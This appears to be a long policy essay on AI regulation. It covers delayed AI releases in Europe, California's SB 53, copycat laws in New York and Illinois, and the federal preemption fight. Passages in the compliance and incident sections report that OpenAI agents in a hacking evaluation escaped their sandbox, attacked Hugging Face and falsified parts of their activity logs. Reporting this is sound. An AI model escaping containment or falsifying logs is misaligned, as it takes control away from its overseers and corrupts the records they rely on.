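The GovAI researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, where it delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases.

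These attributions are tentative because the researchers relied on public sources, where companies have an interest in blaming regulators, and the report has not been formally peer reviewed. John Lidiard, a co-author, was firmer in his comments for *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026). He primarily blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018.

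Meta's dispute over the GDPR shows how a training rule can lead a company to withhold a model. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on European users' posts after privacy groups objected. It said that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The next month it announced that it would not launch its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which would handle images, audio and video as well as text, in the EU. Meta cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to the technology site The Decoder.

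When Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.2 models that September, the licence gave no rights over the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there. It did not exclude them from the text-only models. Because Meta divided the release by type of model, it did not need to train any model twice.

Other companies have mostly delayed products rather than refused to release them. In 2024 OpenAI left the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein out of a wider release of Advanced Voice, a spoken version of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands "Advanced Voice" rollout for ChatGPT, EU left out*. TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN* quoted the explanation that the company was aligning the feature with local requirements. The headline implies that some Europeans had already got round the block by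 using a VPN to disguise their location. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator reached the UK and several other countries in February 2025 and the EU on 13 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025).

Apple's case involves a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals. In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of its assistant, Siri AI, and said the DMA prevented it from offering it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. European users could still have it on Macs and Vision headsets, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), so the obstacle applied only to some devices. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that Apple had proposed an EU version that limited the data virtual assistants could reach. By Apple's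 account, the Commission did not accept it. Apple was therefore willing to split the product, and its dispute with the regulator was about whether the European version complied.

Apple's earlier set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, reached the EU about five months after other markets. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman considers a similar delay the best case for Siri AI, according to 24tv.ua's *Siri на базі ШІ затримується в ЄС*, a Ukrainian news report from October 2026. He also reported that Apple may hope frustrated customers will press regulators to give way, though Apple has not confirmed this. If he is right, withholding the assistant also serves as an exit threat.

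Companies staged several assistants by region in autumn 2026. They can act in a user's other apps, and so handle a great deal of personal data:

- Meta launched Muse in the United States only, in early September, as NDTV's *Meta Rolls Out Muse, But Not Everyone Is Sure About Privacy* (2026) reported. It reached the UK in late November, after talks with the privacy and competition regulators. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme and changed its terms and conditions, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).
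- Google blocked Gemini Spark in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and gave no reason, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*.
- OpenAI introduced its "dots" agents on 29 September and excluded the same countries for subscribers to its Pro plan, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show. In early December it opened dots to users there, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).
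- Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview since 21 October, had not reached European consumers by 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, a brief report on a small news site.

In Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, attributes such delays to the EU's strict technology laws. That is plausible for dots and Muse, but without a stated reason it remains an inference. Europe seems to receive new models on time but to wait for some of the products built on them. Eight days after introducing dots, OpenAI began a global rollout of GPT-6 in ordinary chat. The GovAI researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK between January and May 2026.

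Some restrictions begin in the United States. The GovAI researchers point to models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that developers released only to selected organisations, and to US export controls that led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and the widely available Fable. They suggest that American national security policy may now keep more frontier AI from Europeans than European regulation does. Before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, although OpenAI had given the Commission access to one of its new models, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. Because Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, the EU could not influence the company simply by threatening to shut it out of a market of 450 million people.

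### Whether the strictest rule became the global one

The claim has mostly failed for rules on deployment. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Apple have all kept products out of Europe while selling them elsewhere, rather than applying European limits everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this of the DMA because they thought companies could easily and profitably behave differently in different places. They also warned that the DMA might affect how big companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would, and that suppliers might launch in other markets first. All three predictions fit the Siri case.

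Engler's remark about flexible code has held up better than his claim about platforms. Meta, which runs some of the world's largest platforms, launched Muse one country at a time, although Engler thought companies would be reluctant to make a website work differently for users in different places. His chatbot notice is a better candidate for global spread because it costs so little, and no company in these cases attributed a delay to such a notice.

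Training rules are harder to judge. The GDPR covers the personal data used to train models, and a company that leaves Europeans' posts out of its training data leaves them out for users everywhere. In that limited sense, Meta's pause in 2024 also changed the model it could offer Americans. But Americans did not get the privacy protection that Europeans had, because Meta could go on training on American posts. A company can apply a rule about whose data it may use to some people and not others, even when it trains one model for everyone. A rule that required developers to remove dangerous biological data would protect people wherever they live.

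There is little direct evidence yet on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The GovAI researchers found no strong sign that the Act had delayed any release, but its provisions for these models had applied for only ten months of the period they studied, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Delays are also a poor measure of whether a rule has spread. A developer that changed its training or testing to satisfy the EU and sold the same model everywhere would release it in Europe on time and would not appear among the 68 cases.

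## California's power over developers based in the state

California could be strict with carmakers because its residents bought many cars but its factories built few. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are based in the state, which gives California more direct legal authority over their laboratories, but they can also threaten to leave.

### How much of the industry is there

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Meta in Menlo Park and Google in Mountain View, though Google runs its DeepMind laboratory from London. Developers based outside California include Microsoft in Washington State, xAI's owner SpaceX in Texas, and the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Four of those five have their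 headquarters or parent company in California. The estimate is rough, because Brookings also wrote that no existing model passed the law's computing threshold, while Epoch AI had counted three by May 2026.

People often say that California has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Governor Newsom (2024) used this figure in his SB 1047 veto message, where he called the companies "leading" without defining the word or naming a source. Fortune (2024) reported them as the 50 "largest". Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so most of the 50 must do something else. The figure describes California's AI industry in general and doesn't measure the state's share of frontier research, staff or computing power.

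Investment is even more concentrated. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026. The newspaper describes this as about 90% of American venture capital and also as three times more than every other state combined, which is inconsistent because 90% would be nine times the rest. About half of the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the newspaper reports that the funding helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. If one developer left, it could therefore cost the state a great deal.

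### What ties developers to the state

Computing sites do little to keep a developer in California. Researchers in San Francisco can train a model on chips in another state, and the largest developers already work this way. OpenAI uses a large site in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its main data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. A company's legal seat does even less to keep it in California, because the company can change it with paperwork.

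Skilled staff are much harder to move. California law voids most non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Suppose a developer with 1,000 researchers moves to Texas and 300 of them refuse to go. They could join a rival in San Francisco the following week, and the developer could not stop them by contract, though it could still sue anyone who took trade secrets. In a state that enforces such clauses, some of the 300 might move rather than spend a year out of work. The ban therefore makes relocating riskier, especially for a developer whose rivals stay. If several developers left together, staff who stayed behind would have fewer local employers to join.

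Investors are a weaker tie. Many have offices near the developers, but it is easier to move money to another state than to move people. The investment figures show where the money went, but they are not evidence that it would stay in California if a developer left. Nobody outside the companies knows how many researchers would refuse to move, either, so officials have to guess at the cost of relocating, as Swire predicted.

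### Threats to leave and the veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and, later, SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill and called the risks "hypothetical". Critics including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, said it would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

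OpenAI came closest to threatening to leave California over SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but he did not say that OpenAI would. Elon Musk had announced in July that he would move SpaceX and the social network X to Texas, but he gave a California law on schools and gender identity as the reason, and he publicly supported SB 1047 a month later.

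SB 1047 would have covered any company doing business in California whose models met its thresholds, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A developer that moved its laboratory to Texas but kept its Californian customers would therefore have faced the same duties. Leaving made sense only if companies feared that the legislature would later pass rules tied to location.

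Newsom's message does not mention companies leaving the state. He objected that the bill chose models by their cost and computing power when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He rejected the argument that California should leave the subject alone, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

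Other accounts give more weight to the industry. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Newsom thought the rules could burden the state's leading AI companies, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Both explanations are plausible without relocation, since a governor may hesitate to slow an industry his state relies on even if he is sure it will stay. Newsom could also have believed the warnings about departures and chosen not to say so in writing. But without a credible threat to leave or an official who gave relocation as the reason, the veto is weak evidence of competition for mobile firms.

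A threat to leave featured more directly in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The company began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if opponents blocked the plan. OpenAI denied that it intended to move. The following month, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that Bonta had secured concessions, including a promise that OpenAI would remain in California. He could bargain for them because OpenAI needed him not to oppose its plan. He has no such power over Google or Meta, which were never charities.

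### The terms of SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

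| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | Yes, with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions | Must add summaries of risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Must also be truthful about following their own framework |
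| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Must also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish, follow and yearly review a frontier AI framework | No | Yes, and explain any material change within 30 days |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |

Besides the usual tests and safeguards, the framework must cover how the developer uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. But the statute does not set the level of risk at which a developer must act. The whistleblower chapter covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

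Besides the audits and the shutdown provision, SB 53 dropped the safeguards that SB 1047 would have required before training began. Its penalties are also lower. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers.

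SB 53's definitions cover developers located outside California and, unlike SB 1047's, even those that do no business there. Read literally, they require a company in Paris that trains a large enough model and releases it only in Europe to publish a report. But a state court can hear a case only if the company has some connection to California, and the Constitution limits how far states may regulate conduct elsewhere, though *Ross* shows that this limit is loose for products sold in the state. Selling to Californians would probably be enough of a connection. A developer that keeps its Californian customers therefore gains almost nothing under SB 53 by moving its headquarters out of the state.

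### The first year of compliance

For the major developers, which had already published frameworks, the new element was the duty to follow them. Within six weeks, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking that duty (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's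 office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

This dispute reveals a weakness in the law. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less or to write vaguely. They may also change a promise if they publish the change and a justification. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. The finding does not show that SB 53 caused this, and competition between the companies would be reason enough.

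The July attack on Hugging Face tested the duty to report incidents. An official from the governor's emergency services office told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the statute's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody reported any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion looks narrower, since it applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs, so the state could have argued that the fourth category applied. It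 would also have had to show the higher catastrophic risk.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can check the documents developers publish, but the law keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries out of public records. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Neither the Midas Project's accusation nor the July attack has led to a known penalty under the law.

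Bonta turned to older and broader laws. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The requested penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging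 Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

### Whether headquarters add to the state's power

Several writers think hosting the developers gives California unusual influence. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, expects SB 53 to shape company practices nationwide because most frontier developers are based in the state and do substantial business there. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* also attributes the wide effect of California's technology laws to the number of large companies based there. Brookings makes a similar prediction because it thinks companies are unlikely to run different safety practices in different states. This non-divisibility argument would hold for any state where the developers could not avoid doing business.

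Having developers' headquarters in the state seems to add little to California's power over what they publish. SB 53 applies wherever the developer is based, and a framework posted on a website is visible everywhere. A state can also sue a company over its products without hosting its headquarters. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT when California filed its case.

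The location of a developer's headquarters should matter more for what happens inside its laboratory, because California's employment law covers the staff and its courts can more easily enforce an order against a company based in the state. Even so, Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times. SB 53 gives officials summaries written by the developer but no right to inspect. California has therefore made little use of its advantage over a distant regulator.

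Hosting the industry has not made it easier for California to pass strict rules. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against even SB 53, according to Tran, although Brookings describes the industry's response to the law as cautiously supportive. By contrast, in September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, which are AI products designed for personal conversation. That law applies to chatbots used in California, so a company cannot avoid it by moving. Child safety is also a more popular cause than catastrophic risk, which may explain the difference just as well.

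After the July attack, the politics changed more than any company's location did. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required one. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. This fits Swire's observation that a visible disaster can overcome a concentrated industry for a while.

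Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI will be a better test of the power California gets from having developers based there. Fear of losing the industry did not stop the attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor, from suing one of the two companies that account for about half of the state's AI venture capital. If the court orders OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models, California will have controlled conduct that a state where OpenAI only has customers could hardly see. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

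## How state frontier AI laws spread and the federal effort to override them

New York and Illinois have adopted much of SB 53's text, although neither state has a leading frontier developer's headquarters to lose. This is the clearest case so far of de jure spread in frontier AI. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to stop or replace state AI laws, and Congress could undo the spread with a single statute.

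### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York therefore did not begin by copying California. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

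Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's and removed the audit requirement and the test of computing cost. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules without a new statute.

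Illinois then borrowed from both states. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. The votes were 110–0 and 52–5, according to the software vendor Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. The table below draws mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

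| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (final) | Illinois SB 315 | What happened to the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; "large" above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Copied; New York gave up its $100 million computing-cost test |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Same | Same, from 2028 | Copied |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers, with more from large ones | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Copied; Illinois added the format |
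| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | New York kept its shorter deadline and Illinois copied it |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 | New York cut it to match California; Illinois enacted it |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year, with a fee | Added by New York, extended by Illinois |
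| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York | Raised by New York, copied by Illinois |

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the statute, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework. Under the published text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the Indian carpet makers did, and a vaguely worded framework makes the audit easier to pass.

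Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors, because financial auditors tend to lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers tend to lack auditing experience. Two California laws from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, address AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models. Rules about who may audit do not require developers to hire an auditor, but they could increase the number of auditors available to meet the Illinois requirement.

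Illinois also copied a weakness in California's law by defining a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does. Shortly after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Hugging Face was attacked, and a California official later said the attack fell below California's threshold. A similar attack could therefore go unreported in Illinois too, despite its shorter deadline.

### Imitation, with some additions

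The shared numbers and wording rule out coincidence, and legislators acknowledge the borrowing. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws. Another Illinois bill, which has not been enacted, drew on EU law. It would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the basis for the Code of Practice.

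Competition for developers explains little of this. Hochul complained about vagueness, and Pritzker presented his law as proof that Illinois was a "national leader" in setting guardrails, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). A governor who wants credit for leading has a reason to add to the laws he copies.

The changes to New York's bill resemble Magnuson's race to the middle, since the state gave up an unusual rule for a familiar one. Illinois does not fit that pattern, because it enacted the audit that New York had just dropped. Each later law is at least as strict as SB 53 on nearly every point in the table, but most of the added requirements are cheap for companies of this size. Illinois postponed the expensive one, the audit, until 2028, which leaves developers time to seek a federal override. Across the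 three laws, states have copied a modest core and added to it, but have not yet shown the sustained tightening that "race to the top" implies.

In Vogel's version of the California effect, exporters lobby other governments to match the strict rule, but the recorded lobbying on AI has aimed to block or override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that major technology firms increasingly press Congress for a federal standard that would displace them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked fragmentation, but he signed it.

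The market may still extend the Illinois audit beyond the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already form a de facto national standard, because developers will operate in those states as well as elsewhere. This is hard to test for frameworks, because the main developers published theirs before any law required them. The audit will be a better test, since no state has required one before. A developer normally has one framework and one set of internal controls, so an audit for Illinois examines practices that affect customers everywhere, and publishing the result costs nothing extra. Illinois could thus set the audit rule for the country, even though its market is much smaller than California's.

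### Colorado and Utah

Colorado weakened its law instead. Its 2024 AI Act covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

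The suits probably contributed, but they were not the only pressure, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once, in 2025. As with SB 1047, moving a laboratory would not have helped a company that wanted to keep its customers in the state, so suing was more useful than threatening to leave.

Utah's House Bill 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, was closer to frontier safety. It used California's computing threshold, a $500 million revenue test and a 15-day reporting deadline, and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting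 state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Both states acted under pressure from the federal government, not because a neighbour had a laxer law. Colorado also faced pressure from a company. This resembles harmonisation by a higher authority, except that the federal government had passed no law that the states had to follow.

Most states are still trying to regulate AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, though these were usually narrower than the bills governors had previously vetoed. But some Republican leaders cited the president's order when they blocked bills.

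### The federal moves

The broadest federal attempt to override state AI laws was the first to fail. In 2025 the federal budget package contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws that limited or regulated AI models and systems. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts.

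President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to have the attorney general set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot itself cancel a state law, an objection that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has raised since the order appeared. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

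On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force of its own.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, followed on 1 July with a proposed policy statement. It relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that a federal scheme can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress never expressly said so. The commission gave Colorado's AI Act as an example. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and courts would decide whether its preemption argument is valid.

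In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. On 23 July they introduced the draft's provisions on severe risk as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

The bill took much of its content from the states. It uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and the same figures for catastrophic harm, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. SB 53's text has thus begun to spread upward, as California's car standards did before it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes several provisions that go further than SB 53:

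- Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. The very largest would also keep a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, a question the Illinois audit does not reach.
- The definition of an incident would cover theft of model weights and loss of control, apparently without requiring that anyone be hurt.
- Fines would run to $1 million per violation per day.
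- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days at a time on finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The federal bill's definition of a large developer also depends on spending. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws.

In exchange, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new", since Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute it targets. Rules for companies that only use AI would survive, as would laws protecting minors and laws of general application. The bill would probably not affect Bonta's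 suit against OpenAI, which rests on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Ceilings and floors

Section 9 as introduced is ceiling preemption, in which federal law overrides both stricter and weaker state rules, whereas floor preemption overrides only weaker ones. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, with Illinois at 7, New York at 6, California at 5 and every other state at 0. Suppose also that developers follow the strictest state's rule nationwide because running different safety practices in each state costs too much.

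| Federal law | Nationwide practice under a ceiling | Nationwide practice under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule of 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Federal rule of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Federal rule of 8, after which California moves to 9 | 8 | 9 |

With no federal law, nationwide practice would be at 7. A weak federal ceiling therefore ends the California effect and lowers standards even in states that never passed a law, because residents there had also benefited from the Illinois rule. A weak floor changes almost nothing. The 2025 moratorium was in effect a ceiling of 0, since it offered no federal rule in place of the state ones.

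A strict federal rule has the same immediate effect whether it sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws on several points, so its ceiling would matter mostly later, when a state wanted to respond to a new danger. With a floor, that state could act and market pressure could spread its rule, but with a ceiling, any tightening would have to wait for Congress or for regulators acting within the powers Congress had given them. The Clean Air Act waiver for California's car standards is a compromise between the two, because it limits how many standards carmakers face while letting California be stricter.

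The example assumes that developers cannot vary their practices by state. If they can, a federal floor does more, because it protects people in the 47 states that have no such law. The example also measures strictness with one number, though an actual federal law could be stricter on audits and looser on deadlines. A ceiling would then raise some protections and lower others.

Developers should prefer a federal ceiling to a federal floor, even if they already comply with the strictest state's rules. Either would bind rivals that now do less, which is the advantage Vogel expects compliant exporters to want, but only a ceiling would also protect developers from stricter state rules in future.

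### The case for one national rule and the case against

The strongest argument for a national rule is that the harm crosses state lines. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risk. Federal law could also give officials powers that New York or Illinois would struggle to use over a distant laboratory.

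Industry puts more weight on cost. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, said that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of states where compliance is too hard. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions.

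The cost argument is weak for frontier safety laws. They exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, and Latham & Watkins tells clients that programmes built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois. A developer that reports incidents within 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent, and within 72 hours otherwise, meets the deadlines in all three states. The argument is stronger for laws on chatbots, hiring and age checks, where definitions differ and duties can conflict, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place.

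Opponents object partly to the timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to build. Until then, even a strict federal ceiling would be weak in practice. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the July bill sets no end date. Two hundred and three legislators from 42 states opposed even the three-year version, partly because they expected companies to use it in court against other state laws.

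State laws also allow experiment. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the audit requirement supports this view to some extent, since Illinois enacted one before Congress did. Virginia has also ordered a study of independent verifiers. States learn less when they copy one another's definitions, as the incident clause shows, but a federal ceiling would prevent them from correcting errors in those definitions. Present evidence favors a federal floor, because it keeps the benefit of a national minimum and the three state laws are too similar to add much cost. That could change if many more states wrote conflicting audit or reporting rules.

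The details of preemption have already changed some groups' positions. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, was among those that challenged the June draft's preemption clause. The group backed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to a statement from Trahan's office published by Capitol Releases.

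### The incoming Congress

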